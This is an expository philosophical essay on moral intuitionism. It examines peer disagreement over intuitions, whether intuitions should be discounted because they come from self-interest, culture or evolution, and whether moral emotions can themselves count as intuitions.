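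This reply saves Ann from spinelessness, but Beth can use it against Ann in the same way. It also implies that the more two people disagree about, the less their disagreement should trouble them. A slaveholder who disagreed with abolitionists about race, scripture and property as well as slavery could have dismissed them more easily than he could dismiss a neighbour who questioned only slavery.

Thoughtful people also disagree about conciliation, which creates a further difficulty for it. Elga (2010) acknowledges in *How to disagree about how to disagree* that a policy of always conciliating can give incoherent advice when the dispute is about how to respond to disagreement. He proposes conciliating on many matters but not on that one. Sidgwick has less need of such an exception because his condition concerns only the highest degree of certainty. He can accept that nobody is certain of the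 condition and still think it reasonable.

### Does my own intuition count for more?

The usual definition of a peer, which requires the two people to share their evidence, is also hard to apply to moral intuitions. If an intuition is itself evidence, as Huemer thinks, two people with opposite intuitions have different evidence. In *Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters*, Mogensen discusses what he calls brute conflicts, in which neither ignorance of the facts nor faulty reasoning explains why people's intuitions differ.

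Ralph Wedgwood, whom Mogensen quotes, thinks a person may reasonably stand firm when her intuition conflicts with someone else's. On his view, she may base a moral belief directly on her own present intuition, without first checking that her intuitions are reliable. She can't do the same with the other person's intuition, because she knows of it only from his report. She can therefore stand firm without thinking that she is a better judge than he is.

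Mogensen objects that Wedgwood's view gives the wrong result when a person disagrees with herself. In a variant of Switch called Loop, the side track curves back towards the five, so turning the trolley saves them only because it hits the one person and stops. Mogensen imagines reading the case carefully and intuiting that he may turn the trolley. After a cigarette break, he rereads it just as carefully and intuits that he may not. He now only remembers the first intuition, so on Wedgwood's view he could side with the second unless he had independent reason to trust the first. It seems more reasonable for him to suspend judgment about Loop, though not about Switch or Footbridge.

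Wedgwood says that if he learned he would one day admire the police for torturing suspects, he would conclude that his moral sense was going to deteriorate. Mogensen agrees, but he thinks Wedgwood's self-knowledge justifies this conclusion. Either Wedgwood's present self or his future self must be badly mistaken. He can check his present self for obvious bias and poor judgment, but he knows almost nothing about what will happen to his future self. In Loop, nothing of this kind favours the second reading over the first.

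If people should trust their own past and future intuitions as much as their present ones, Mogensen sees no good reason why they should trust other people's less. He supports this with a thought experiment of Parfit's, in which surgeons transplant each half of a person's brain into a different body. Both resulting people remember his life and share his character, but they can't both be him because they are two different people. It would be odd for him to discount their intuitions just because of that. Mogensen concludes that, other things being equal, learning that someone else has an intuition gives a person as much reason to believe it as having it herself would. He therefore thinks that both sides should suspend judgment in a brute conflict of intuitions.

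Huemer observes that hardly anyone gives other people's intuitions this much weight. Some of the extra weight people give their own intuitions is easy to defend, since a person usually knows how carefully she considered a case but not how carefully a stranger did. The rest is harder to justify if, as Mogensen argues, she gives it only because the intuition is hers.

Robert Audi and David Enoch resist conciliation in another way. Bedke reports that they think not sharing an intuition may itself be evidence that someone isn't a peer. In extreme cases nearly everyone would agree. Elga normally defers to his weather forecaster, but says he would decide she was crazy if she predicted a rain of eggplants. Most of us would react similarly to a man who saw nothing wrong with torturing a child for fun. It is much less reasonable to react this way when Sidgwick denies that promises bind in themselves.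 Someone who took that denial as proof of Sidgwick's poor judgment could never learn from him that she was wrong.

### A box of thermometers

Sinnott-Armstrong compares relying on an intuition that other people don't share to picking a thermometer at random from a box of a hundred, some of which we know are unreliable. We would not trust its reading without checking it. Bedke thinks this overstates the problem. A person can sometimes be justified in believing her eyes even when other people report that something looks different to them. Someone looking at a red car in good light can reasonably go on believing it is red, even if one passer-by calls it green.

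Sinnott-Armstrong's thermometer comparison is more or less apt depending on how many of the thermometers are faulty. If 95 out of 100 work, a reading from one picked at random is fairly good evidence. If people split evenly over a yes-or-no question, half of them are wrong, and an intuition picked at random is no better than a coin toss. But a person may have reason to trust her own intuition more than a random one. She may know that she had no stake in the question and understood the case better than most people who answered it. If her only reason is that the intuition is hers, the comparison seems fair.

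### Finding an expert without the answers

Anyone who knows that biologists agree about evolution need not be troubled by the public's disagreement about it. In *Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise* (2008), McGrath asks whether agreement among experts could settle moral controversies in a similar way. Some people may well be much better than others at answering moral questions, but she thinks we can't tell who they are. According to Sherman, this is because there is no independent and uncontroversial check on who gets moral questions right, and because philosophers have long studied these questions without reaching agreement. She concludes that our beliefs on hotly contested moral questions fail Sidgwick's condition and do not amount to knowledge.

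Thomas Kelly notes that evidence of people's track records is much easier to find in some fields than in others. If Ann wants to know whether Beth is a good judge of moral questions, she can only compare Beth's past answers with her own, which makes her own views the standard. Even a long record of agreement may not help. Mogensen imagines two people who agree on every moral question except whether consensual incest is wrong. Their shared record doesn't show which of them to trust about incest, and their disagreement suggests that how well someone judges other moral questions is a poor guide to how well they judge this one.

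Rawls avoids this circle by defining a competent judge in terms of intelligence, knowledge, openness and sympathy rather than correct verdicts. McGrath could reply that we have no independent check on whether such people reach the right verdicts either. But traits like these lead to better judgments on other subjects, which gives us some reason to expect the same in ethics.

McGrath came to accept an argument of this kind. In *McGrath on Moral Knowledge* (2011), Nathan King argued that her main premise was poorly supported. In a passage that Sherman quotes, he pointed out that abolitionists had good reason to think that money had distorted the moral judgment of those who profited from the slave trade, and McGrath agreed. Nobody has independently confirmed that financial interests make people's moral views less accurate, but, as Sherman says, we know that they distort other kinds of judgment.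 McGrath then challenged her critics to name a current controversy in which one side clearly depends on bad arguments, false information or obvious bias. Sherman tentatively suggests the disputes about same-sex marriage and equality between men and women.

Without some way to tell better judges from worse, the equal weight view can have alarming results. Sherman cites a 2014 Gallup poll in which large majorities of Americans thought human cloning wrong. He tentatively sees nothing inherently wrong with it. If he had to treat everyone as a peer, he would have to become highly confident that it is inherently wrong. This seemingly humble rule would make him surer than he was before, on a question many respondents may have thought very little about. His new confidence would be justified only if the respondents judged independently and were each more likely than not to be right.

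A full count would also have to include people who have died. Killoren, in *Moral intuitions, reliability and disagreement*, considers whether most of our peers and superiors throughout history would have had the intuition that the kind of slavery practised in the American South was permissible. Sherman doubts it, partly because most surviving opinions come from powerful people, who were the most likely to benefit from slavery. Even if Killoren's suggestion were true, we could discount many of those intuitions for the reason King gives.

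### Dissent that nobody has voiced

A proposition can go undisputed by luck. Suppose a tyrant kills everyone who denies that he has a right to rule. The survivors all agree that he has this right, but their agreement should not make anyone more confident that he does. Agreement seems just as irrelevant if the people who would have dissented were never born because an epidemic killed their parents.

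But merely possible disagreement can't always count, because for any proposition we can imagine an intelligent being who denies it. Klenk discusses a narrower idea, that possible disagreement matters when it could easily have been actual. Some philosophers argue on this basis that evolution undermines all moral beliefs that are meant to be objective, since our ancestors might have evolved to have different moral beliefs. To apply the idea, we would have to decide which alternative histories could easily have happened, and whether the beings in them would have been our peers. A creature that evolved to feel no sympathy would probably disagree with us about kindness, but we might have as much reason to suspect its judgment as our own.

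Sidgwick's argument gives an intuitionist a reason to look for real critics. If everyone she has asked shares her religion and social class, she has not yet learned much about whether a thoughtful person would disagree. The argument doesn't require her to answer imaginary critics, because it deals only with the judgment of "some other mind".

### What do philosophers disagree about?

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers, asked professional philosophers which positions they accepted or leaned towards:

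| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Switch | Turn the trolley 63%, don't turn it 13% |
| Footbridge | Push the man 22%, don't push him 56% |
| Normative theory | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |

The remaining respondents gave other answers, such as "undecided." Respondents could choose more than one option on the question about theory. Virtue ethics is the view that ethics should start from good character rather than from duties or outcomes.

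Among the philosophers who took a side, more than four fifths would turn the trolley and almost three quarters would not push the man. No moral theory came close to a majority. Under Sidgwick's condition, the verdict against pushing is not certain if even a few of the philosophers who would push the man are as good at judging such cases as those who wouldn't, however large the majority against them.

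Intuitionists used to explain disagreement by finding fault with those who disagreed. According to Bedke, Clarke thought that stupidity, corruption or perverseness could make people doubt self-evident truths. Price suggested instead that someone may grasp a self-evident truth only imperfectly because their intuition of it is faint and obscure. But Clarke's explanation hardly fits the philosophers in the survey. Critics add that if careful thought revealed moral truths, the people who have thought about them longest should agree more than they do.

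Later intuitionists argue that people disagree less about basic moral principles than it seems. Many moral disputes come from disagreement about non-moral facts. Two cooks who both accept that inflicting undeserved pain is prima facie wrong may disagree about boiling lobsters alive only because one thinks lobsters feel pain. Other disputes are about how much weight each duty has. People who disagree about pushing the man off the footbridge can still accept the same prima facie duties, and Ross claimed to know only those duties.

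Bedke adds that people with opposite judgments may have the same intuitions. Some of the philosophers who said in the survey that they would push the man may still find pushing him intuitively wrong, as consequentialists do with Transplant. Their answers therefore needn't show that the intuition against pushing varies from person to person.

These replies don't remove every disagreement. Ross and Sidgwick knew the same facts about promises, and they disagreed about whether promises bind in themselves, not about how much weight promises carry. Perhaps they shared an intuition even here, since Sidgwick too started from ordinary morality. If so, they drew different conclusions from the same evidence, which brings them closer to being peers in the strict sense and makes it harder for either to dismiss the other.

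## Which intuitions should be discounted because of their origin?

Abolitionists had good reason to discount the moral judgment of people who profited from the slave trade, since the money would have made the trade seem acceptable to them whether or not it was. An intuitionist can apply the same reasoning to her own intuitions. She should give an intuition less weight if it is well explained by something that would have produced it even if it were false.

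Suppose it seems fair to a landlord that tenants should pay for repairs. To use invented figures, suppose also that the claim is as likely to be true as false, that half of all landlords judge it on its merits and are right 80 per cent of the time, and that self-interest always makes it seem fair to the other half. The claim will then seem fair to 90 per cent of landlords if it is true, and to 60 per cent if it is false. So given the landlord's intuition, the claim is only 60 per cent likely to be true, rather than the 80 per cent it would be if all landlords judged it on its merits. But if the claim seems unfair to him, self-interest can't be the cause, and the claim is 80 per cent likely to be false.

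The rule therefore counts only against intuitions that a bias favours. Huemer (2008) explains in *Revisionary Intuitionism* that it provides only an undercutting defeater, meaning a reason to doubt that these intuitions are good evidence, so it can't show that they are false.

An evolutionary explanation is also not enough to discount an intuition. Natural selection explains eyesight too, and nobody distrusts eyesight for that reason, because animals need to see where predators are. Huemer thinks values are different because accurate factual beliefs help an animal reach its goals, while its values determine what those goals are. The goals that lead to the most descendants need not be the right ones.

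### Evidence for self-interest, culture and evolution

The clearest evidence that self-interest influences intuitions about fairness comes from experiments that give people a stake at random. In a 1997 review, the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein describe experiments in which pairs of students played the two sides in a lawsuit, with an injured motorcyclist suing a driver for $100,000. Both sides read the same papers. On average, the students who played the motorcyclist put a fair settlement about $17,700 higher than those who played the driver. They also expected the judge to award about $14,500 more, even though students earned money for accurate predictions. Since the fair sum can't depend on which role a student was given, the roles must have influenced what seemed fair.

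In a later version, some students read the papers before they knew which side they were on. Only 6 per cent of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 28 per cent of the others. Warning students about the bias did little good, because they expected to find it in their opponents. Making them list the weaknesses in their own case helped more. But the students were judging a sum of money, so the results don't show that self-interest could make a basic moral principle seem true.

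Researchers can't randomly assign people to cultures, so they have to compare groups. Huemer cites a catalogue in which 1,045 societies practised polygamy at least occasionally and 186 were exclusively monogamous. He admits that what people do doesn't prove what they find intuitive, but he doubts that so many societies would have kept a practice that struck their members as wrong.

Philosophers disagree about how much intuitions about thought experiments vary between demographic groups. Joshua Knobe is impressed by how often very different groups show the same pattern. Stephen Stich and Edouard Machery replied to him in 2023 by pointing to many studies that had found differences. A study of trolley cases by Edmond Awad and colleagues, with 70,000 participants in 42 countries, gives some support to both sides. In every country, more people accepted turning the trolley than pushing the man,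 but the share who accepted each act varied considerably. Local culture may therefore help explain why someone rejects pushing the man, but probably not why she finds it worse than turning the trolley.

Evolutionary influence is the hardest to establish. Huemer suspects it in several common beliefs, including that people owe much more to their kin than to others, that loyalty to one's own society is a virtue, and that promiscuity is desirable in men but not in women. He can easily see why selection would have favored people who held these beliefs, but finds it hard to explain why the beliefs would be true. The evidence would be stronger if an intuition appeared in societies with little else in common and matched the predictions of evolutionary theory in detail. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would not die for one brother, but would for two brothers or eight cousins. If people's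 sense of obligation did fade in proportion to shared genes, selection would be a good explanation. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, warns that authors' opinions about which moral views evolution can explain tend to match the moral views they already held.

Critics also risk counting every result against an intuition, blaming culture if it varies between societies and evolution if it doesn't. But people would also agree if they were all recognising the same truth. Agreement is a sign of evolutionary bias only if there is separate reason to think that selection would have produced the intuition even if it were false.

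### The reversal test

People tend to prefer things as they are, which psychologists call status quo bias. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a check for it in 2006. If someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity, she should ask whether it would also be bad to reduce it. If she objects to both changes, she has to explain why the present amount is about the best one. If she can't, she has reason to suspect that she favours it only because she is used to it.

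Bostrom and Ord's main example is human intelligence. Someone who opposes raising it would usually oppose lowering it too. She may have a good reason, such as the risk of any large change, so Bostrom and Ord add a second step. Suppose a chemical in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and a permanent medical treatment would cancel the effect. Most people would accept the treatment. If the chemical later disappeared, everyone would become cleverer than before unless doctors undid the treatment. Anyone who would not want it undone has some reason to think that raising intelligence would have been good in the first place.

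A person can use the test without knowing the right answer. If it seems obvious to her that people in rich countries give about the right amount to the poor abroad, she can ask whether it would be wrong to give half as much or twice as much. But the test works only for questions about more or less of something, so it doesn't help her decide whether a doctor may kill one patient to save five.

### Overgeneralisation and formal intuitions

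Huemer turns the discounting rule into a method for building an ethical theory, with four instructions:

- Rely on a large body of intuitions that fit together, not on any single one.
- Avoid intuitions that few people share, that belong to one culture, or that praise one's own society at the expense of others.
- Distrust intuitions that favour behaviour likely to leave more descendants, especially if they don't fit with other intuitions.
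- Distrust intuitions that favour oneself.

He expects this method to overturn most of conventional sexual morality, except for what follows from general principles of benevolence and respect. He also thinks Peter Singer was already using something like it when he defended infanticide in some circumstances. Singer pointed out that people have evolved to protect babies, that babies look small and helpless, and that Plato, Aristotle and Seneca approved of killing deformed infants. The last point is weaker than the others. It shows that horror at infanticide is not universal, but the ancient philosophers' culture could have distorted their intuitions just as ours could have distorted ours.

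Huemer thinks that abstract principles are less exposed to these biases than verdicts on cases. Hardly anyone has strong feelings about the claim that a being has a right to something only if it can desire that thing. But abstract principles are prone to what he calls overgeneralisation, in which people judge a general claim by the typical cases that come to mind and overlook the others. For example, it seems true that if one event caused another, the second would not have happened without the first. Huemer describes two assassins, Lefty and Righty, who fire at an informer at about the same moment. Lefty's bullet hits first and kills him, but if Lefty hadn't fired, Righty's bullet would have killed him anyway. Most people who hear this give up the principle.

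A principle of moderate generality, such as "adultery is wrong", can be specific enough for emotion and custom to bias our intuitions about it, and general enough to have exceptions that nobody has thought of. Adding "prima facie" allows for the exceptions, but it makes the principle less useful and doesn't reduce the bias. Ross's duties are principles of this kind. Huemer thinks that intuitionists who weigh intuitions only by their number and strength will probably end up with a system like Ross's.

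Huemer most trusts formal intuitions, which constrain ethical theories without implying that anything in particular is good or bad. One is that "better than" is transitive: if tea is better than coffee and coffee is better than water, tea must be better than water. Another is that if each of two acts is wrong, doing both is also wrong. People have no obvious motive from emotion, custom or self-interest to believe such things.

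Huemer also doubts that these intuitions come from overgeneralising, because people respond differently to proposed counterexamples. Stuart Rachels described a series that begins with a year of the most intense ecstasy. Each later stage lasts twice as long and is slightly less pleasant, and the last is an immensely long period of barely noticeable pleasure. Most people find each stage better than the one before, but many would not choose the last over the first. They regard the case as a paradox rather than calmly giving up transitivity, as they gave up the principle about causes. Huemer takes this as a sign that they have seen something about the nature of "better than".

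But a false principle can produce the same reaction. The principle about truth that fails for "this sentence is false" also seems to follow from the nature of truth, and people call its failure a paradox too. So formal intuitions may be free of the usual biases and still be wrong.

Huemer admits that formal intuitions can't produce an ethical system by themselves, but he thinks they can count against parts of common sense. Suppose one act would harm Ann a little and help Bob more, and another would harm Bob a little and help Ann more. Many people think it is wrong to harm one person for a slightly greater benefit to someone else, so they may have to call both acts wrong. Yet doing both would leave Ann and Bob each better off. If two wrong acts can't be permissible together, this is a problem for the belief about harm. A defender can answer that the second act stops being wrong once someone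 has done the first, and Huemer leaves the matter open.

### Could the rule discount everything?

Sharon Street thinks that natural selection has influenced our values so thoroughly that we have no unaffected ones to correct the rest with. In a passage Huemer quotes, she compares trying to correct them to sorting "contaminated materials with contaminated tools". Street concludes that moral truth depends on our attitudes. If she is right about the influence of natural selection, an intuitionist who thinks moral truth is independent of our attitudes would have to discount every moral intuition.

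Huemer replies that unreliable evidence can still lead to the truth if the accurate parts agree. He imagines six witnesses to a robbery who have not spoken to each other. Two report the same number plate, and the other four each report a different one. A detective can be confident of the number that two of them gave, even though the other four are wrong, because the chance of any two picking the same wrong number at random is about one in 145 million. Similarly, even if only a third of our intuitions were correct, the correct ones might stand out because they fit together.

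A detective can rely on two matching reports if the witnesses had no chance to confer. But false moral intuitions may fit together if they have a common source. An aristocrat's convictions about rank, honour and obedience could support each other well because he learned them all from people who benefited from them.

### Universal benevolence and the badness of pain

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer accept much of Street's argument, but in a 2012 article they try to save Sidgwick's principle of benevolence from it. This principle holds that one individual's good matters no more than anyone else's. According to Hauskeller's *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics* (2015), they argue that selection can't have favoured the principle directly, because acting on it would have reduced our ancestors' chances of leaving descendants. They think we grasp it by reason, which evolved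 because it solved practical problems but came "as a package" that also allows people to do advanced mathematics. By contrast, selection would lead us to expect egoism and partiality towards kin. De Lazari-Radek and Singer therefore discount both, which would remove Sidgwick's dualism of practical reason.

Roger Crisp objects that natural selection would favour concern for both oneself and one's kin, rather than pure egoism or pure benevolence. In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) grant this, but answer that looking after oneself usually helps a person to leave descendants, whereas making sacrifices for strangers usually doesn't. They call their argument "persuasive but not decisive".

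Hauskeller's more basic objection is that if the belief in benevolence is a by-product of a useful ability to reason, we can explain the belief without supposing that it is true. The landlord example supports him. An intuition that no bias favours keeps the weight it had, but in the example it had weight only because I stipulated that landlords who judge on the merits are right 80 per cent of the time. De Lazari-Radek and Singer need some reason to think that people who reason about benevolence get it right.

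Kahane objects that benevolence requires equal regard for everyone's good but doesn't specify what is good for anyone. Beliefs about what is good for people are even easier to explain by evolution than partiality is. The plainest example is the belief that pain is bad, since, as Street remarks, a creature that enjoyed breaking its bones would have had few descendants. Kahane argues that if de Lazari-Radek and Singer discount partiality because of its origin, they must also discount the belief that pain is bad. The views of the good life that remained might be those that selection would never have favoured, such as a life of ascetic contemplation or celibate communion with God.

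De Lazari-Radek and Singer could reply that the badness of pain also seems true on careful reflection, even if evolution explains why we believe in it, but many people say the same about partiality. They could also assume that pain really is bad and conclude that selection happened to push us towards the truth, but a believer in partiality could argue in the same way. They suggest that if evolution can explain every theory of well-being, no theory is worse off than its rivals. Kahane compares this to members of a cult who disagree about why their leader is great, and then learn that they admire him only because someone brainwashed them. He thinks they should not go back to their disagreement as if nothing had happened.

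The most promising way to treat pain differently is to say that anyone who feels it can tell directly that it is bad. Kahane replies that a person may know by introspection what pain is like but not that it is objectively bad. Even if he is wrong, de Lazari-Radek and Singer would be relying on a source of moral knowledge quite different from the general power of reason they appeal to in defending benevolence.

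### May a mother save her own child?

A mother sees two children drowning, her own and a stranger's, and can reach only one. It seems to most people that she may save her own.

A mother who asks whether she may save her own drowning child instead of other people's has a stake in the answer, and Singer and de Lazari-Radek note how closely parents' wellbeing depends on their children's. But if a man without children also has the intuition that she may, his interests don't explain it. The permission can even work against the interests of other parents who accept it, because it allows a stranger to save her own child and leave theirs in the water. Self-interest is a more serious worry when a well-off father asks whether he may buy his son a piano instead of paying for other children's vaccinations.

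The culture of any one society doesn't seem to explain the intuition either. Sidgwick denied that we self-evidently owe more to our own children than to others whose happiness depends equally on us. Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, suspects that the vast majority of rational people would reject such extreme impartiality. Singer and de Lazari-Radek suggest that culture could still have an influence everywhere, because people learn morality from their parents and elders, who may pass on principles that favour parents. This is plausible, but parents also teach children to be fair to strangers, so the fact that parents taught a principle can't be enough to discount it.

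The intuition that parents have a special duty to their own children does worst on the evolutionary test. Parents who cared no more for their own children than for anyone else's would probably have left fewer descendants, whether or not they had such a duty. But this alone doesn't show that the intuition is unreliable. Berker's *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) presents a dilemma for Greene and Singer, who used brain research to discount verdicts such as the one against pushing the man in Footbridge. If they argue only that a verdict comes from an emotional or evolved process, it doesn't follow that the verdict is unreliable. If they argue instead that the process responds to something morally irrelevant, such as how close the victim is, they are relying on a moral judgment, and the brain research adds nothing to the argument.

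Berker also points out that nobody can call emotions unreliable shortcuts in ethics without first knowing the right answers.

The drowning children raise the same difficulty. Evolution may explain why it matters so much to the mother that one of them is hers. Someone who thinks this fact is morally irrelevant will conclude that evolution has misled her, while someone who thinks parents have special duties to their children will conclude that it led her to the truth, as most of us would say it did about pain. They can agree on every detail of the evolutionary history, so their disagreement comes from their prior moral views.

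De Lazari-Radek and Singer leave open whether partiality towards one's children can be justified. In a passage Crisp quotes, they say that the justification must not start from the idea that a strong feeling of rightness makes something true. Crisp accepts this but thinks it applies just as much to universal benevolence. He has nonetheless come to find egoism less secure than utilitarianism. He imagines one planet whose rational inhabitants waste value for no reason, and another whose inhabitants give no special weight to their own good. The first group seems to him more open to the charge of irrationality, and this comparison doesn't depend on how either group evolved.

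### Does a suspect intuition need confirmation?

Sinnott-Armstrong thinks that people need independent confirmation of a moral intuition when emotion or self-interest may have distorted it. Huemer illustrates the argument with juries. A court excludes the defendant's friends and enemies because their feelings might affect their verdict, even though nobody can be sure that they would.

Ballantyne and Thurow's answer, that removing a defeater restores the original justification, works well for some suspected origins. The childless man can set aside the suspicion of self-interest once he notices that he has no stake in the answer. When the suspected cause is culture, removing the doubt is harder to separate from finding new evidence. If a woman discovers that people raised in very different societies share her intuition, she has less reason to attribute it to her upbringing, but their agreement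 is also new evidence for it.

The suspicion about evolution is the hardest to remove, because everyone we could consult is also a product of evolution. The mother may therefore need another justification. She could argue that children do better when each has someone who puts them first. Her belief would then depend on that argument, as Sinnott-Armstrong would expect, and the argument might not support everything she found intuitive. It gives parents a good reason to take special care of their own children, but it is much less clear that it would allow her to save her own child instead of two strangers.

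## Can a moral emotion be an intuition?

A mother who sees her child in the water may be unable to distinguish her terror from her sense that she must save him. Rationalist intuitionists think these are different states. Price granted that feelings may accompany our perception of right and wrong, but Bedke reports that Price regarded them as consequences of that perception, so that we approve of an act because we see that it is right. Sidgwick was more suspicious of feeling because he thought people often mistake a strong feeling for an intuition.

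Affective intuitionists hold that moral emotions can give access to moral truth, so a person may learn that an act is unjust by feeling indignant about it. Hutton, in *Unreliable Emotions and Ethical Knowledge*, points out that everyone already knows that guilt, gratitude and anger exist. The view can therefore explain where moral beliefs start without assuming a special power of rational insight. But its defenders can't exclude mere reactions just by excluding feelings, so they have to say which feelings reveal moral truths.

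### From Brentano to Kauppinen

Franz Brentano gave an early answer in *The Origin of Our Knowledge of Right and Wrong* (1889). People believe many things blindly, from habit or prejudice, but when someone sees that two and two make four, she experiences her judgment as correct. Brentano thought that love and hate can likewise be either blind or experienced as correct. If one animal likes a food that disgusts another, neither is mistaken. But if some creatures loved error for its own sake and hated knowledge, we would think their feelings were wrong. He thought that we experience our own love of knowledge as correct, and that this is how we learn that knowledge is good.

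The diner's revulsion at grubs is like the animals' tastes, so Brentano can set it aside. The slaveholder is a harder case because he may have experienced his admiration for a well-run plantation as correct, and it is hard to see what further test Brentano could offer him.

Max Scheler, writing in the 1910s, distinguished the feeling of a value from the emotions that respond to it. In his view, we feel the injustice of an act and respond to it with indignation. He also held that such feeling can go wrong, as when people who resent a good they cannot have come to feel that it is worthless.

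Recent versions differ over whether an emotion includes a judgment. Roeser thinks it does, and describes moral emotions as felt value judgments that can track objective moral truths. Her view makes it hard to explain how a passenger can fear flying while believing it is safe, since the passenger would then hold contradictory beliefs. Tappolet avoids this problem by comparing emotions to sensory experiences, which can also persist when we don't believe them. Döring, in *Seeing What to Do*, likewise calls emotions "affective perceptions" and adds that they can both motivate an action and make it rational.

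Kauppinen, in *A Humean Theory of Moral Intuition*, argues that some moral intuitions are emotional appearances. They are seemings rather than beliefs, and they consist of emotions. He doesn't call them perceptions because he thinks we perceive a property only if it causes our experience, and he doubts that wrongness causes anything. His main argument is that moral intuitions, unlike other intuitions, can move us to act. He is fairly convinced that giving money to beggars does them no good. Yet when he sees a beggar's weather-worn face on a rainy day, it sometimes seems to him that he ought to give, and he feels a pull to do so. The intuition that nothing can be blue and yellow all over has no such pull.

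Huemer could answer that an emotion merely accompanies the intellectual seeming and provides the pull. Kauppinen's boldest reply is that wrongness may be like funniness. Someone with no sense of humour can learn from other people that a joke is funny, but it can't strike him as funny. If an act is wrong because it merits disapproval from an impartial point of view, perhaps it can't strike anyone as wrong unless they feel disapproval. Price and Huemer would reject this account of wrongness, since they think moral facts don't depend on our responses. But an affective intuitionist doesn't need this account. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* notes, the claim that emotions help justify moral beliefs is logically independent of other sentimentalist claims.

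### Fred watches *Roots*

In *Moral Experience* (2022), Hutton argues from a case that Richard Werner invented. Fred is a utilitarian who has thought carefully about slavery and concluded that it would be justified in a few unusual circumstances. Then he watches *Roots*, a television series about slavery in America, and decides that slavery is obviously wrong and that his theory must be false. Hutton doubts that Fred inferred this from his principles, since they supported the opposite view. He also doubts that Fred suddenly noticed an abstract principle he had missed.

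Hutton then varies the case. Barney has the same beliefs as Fred and understands everything that happens in the series, but he lacks emotional empathy and feels nothing. Hutton sees no reason to expect him to change his mind. Wilma feels what Fred feels, but she reads the novel instead of watching the series, so she sees and hears none of the events. She changes her mind as Fred did. The moral experience therefore seems to come and go with the emotion, and Hutton thinks the simplest explanation is that it consists of the emotion. Hutton thinks a separate moral perception or intuition, caused by the emotion, would have nothing left to explain.

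A rationalist might reply that the series improved Fred's understanding. Hutton says Fred already knew how much suffering slavery caused, but someone can know this and still poorly understand what it is like to watch an owner sell one's child. Emotion may help Fred pay attention to that experience. Barney might then fail to change his mind because he understands less than Hutton supposes. The case also can't show that Fred's new belief is justified, because a skilful propaganda film might use the same emotions to turn an opponent of slavery into a supporter.

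People also make moral judgments without noticing any feeling. Hutton imagines Mr Jaded, a teacher who always recognises rudeness but no longer gets upset by it. He may have emotions that he can't detect. In some experiments, people who saw an emotive picture for about 25 milliseconds showed signs of emotion, such as frowning or sweating, but often reported no feeling. Or Mr Jaded may be inferring from principles or past cases, without being able to state the principles. Kauppinen accepts that by his 468th reading of Footbridge he may feel nothing, and that he would then no longer have the intuition that pushing the man is wrong, only an attraction to believing it. These replies are plausible, but with so many, it is hard to think of a judgment made without feeling that would count against the theory. Hutton at least suggests testing Mr Jaded by measuring his bodily reactions and brain activity.

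### A cheated worker and a missed lunch

Suppose Nadia learns that her employer has withheld a week's wages from a cleaner who can't afford a lawyer, and she is indignant. The next day she misses lunch and gets angry with the same cleaner for leaving a bucket in the corridor. Both times she is angry, and it seems to her that someone has behaved badly.

Hutton would distinguish the two by fittingness. An emotion is fitting when its object really has the property that goes with that type of emotion. Guilt is fitting if the person feeling it did wrong and is to blame for it, admiration if its object is excellent, and anger if the act was an offence. Withholding the wages was an offence and leaving the bucket wasn't, so only Nadia's indignation is fitting.

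Kauppinen looks at what an angry person expects of others. As an impatient driver, he resents people who drive slowly in good weather, but he doesn't expect anyone else to. When someone cuts in front of him, he expects others to blame that driver and is ready to blame those who don't. This test may not exclude Nadia's anger about the bucket, because she may expect everyone to share it. But Kauppinen adds that moral feelings belong to what Hume called the common point of view. To adopt it, Nadia has to set aside her own interests and tastes and imagine the position of everyone involved. She will likely still be indignant about the wages after doing this, but her anger about the bucket probably won't last once she imagines being the cleaner at the end of a shift. Kauppinen discusses a related idea in *A Sentimentalist Solution to the Moral Attitude Problem*, that moral attitudes typically come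 from impartial sympathy with the people an act affects.

Nadia can also consider whether her mood makes sense. Hutton describes a backpacker who feels ill at ease after a mugging and several swindles. His mood makes him quicker to suspect people in a place where suspicion is often justified. Nadia's irritability comes from hunger, and nothing around her makes offences more likely, so she should be wary of her anger. But hunger doesn't prove that her anger is unfitting. If she had heard about the unpaid wages while hungry, her anger would still have been fitting, even if eating had calmed her down, because the cleaner would still not have been paid.

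Hutton uses invented figures to show how such warning signs could help. Amina has 1,000 moral emotions, of which 800 are fitting. She feels embarrassed or otherwise uneasy about 160 of the 200 unfitting ones and 40 of the fitting ones. If she forms a belief only when she has no such unease, she forms 760 true beliefs and 40 false ones, so 95 per cent are true. If she also heeds feelings of doubt, which are equally fallible, she forms 752 true beliefs and only 8 false ones, so about 99 per cent are true.

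The second improvement depends on doubt catching four fifths of the errors that unease missed. That is a reasonable assumption for errors caused by hunger or noise, but not for those caused by prejudice. Someone who learned in childhood to feel disgust at gay couples probably never learned to feel embarrassed by it or to doubt it. If half of Amina's 200 unfitting emotions came from such prejudices, and unease caught only 80 of the rest, she would form 120 false beliefs and 760 true ones. About 86 per cent of her beliefs would then be true, and doubt would raise that figure only slightly.

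Hutton also counts a conflict with existing beliefs as a warning sign, but this sign can mislead. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to report Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but doing so feels wrong, and he lies to protect Jim. If Huck had distrusted his feelings because of this conflict, he would have dismissed a better guide than his beliefs. Hutton allows for such cases by making an exception for people brought up with a thoroughly bad moral outlook, though they are unlikely to know that it applies to them.

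### Do emotions supply reasons or ask for them?

Michael Brady argues that emotions don't justify beliefs the way perceptions do. Monteleone explains the contrast in a review of Brady's *Emotional Insight*. If someone with normal hearing hears a B-flat, that is a reason to believe a B-flat is being played. If she feels afraid, she normally looks for something that makes her situation dangerous. When a lion frightens her, her fear holds her attention on it until she notices its claws and teeth. These are her real reasons for thinking it dangerous, and once she has them, her fear adds nothing. Brady therefore calls an emotion a proxy for reasons. On his view, once Nadia knows what her employer did, her indignation would give her no further reason to think it was wrong.

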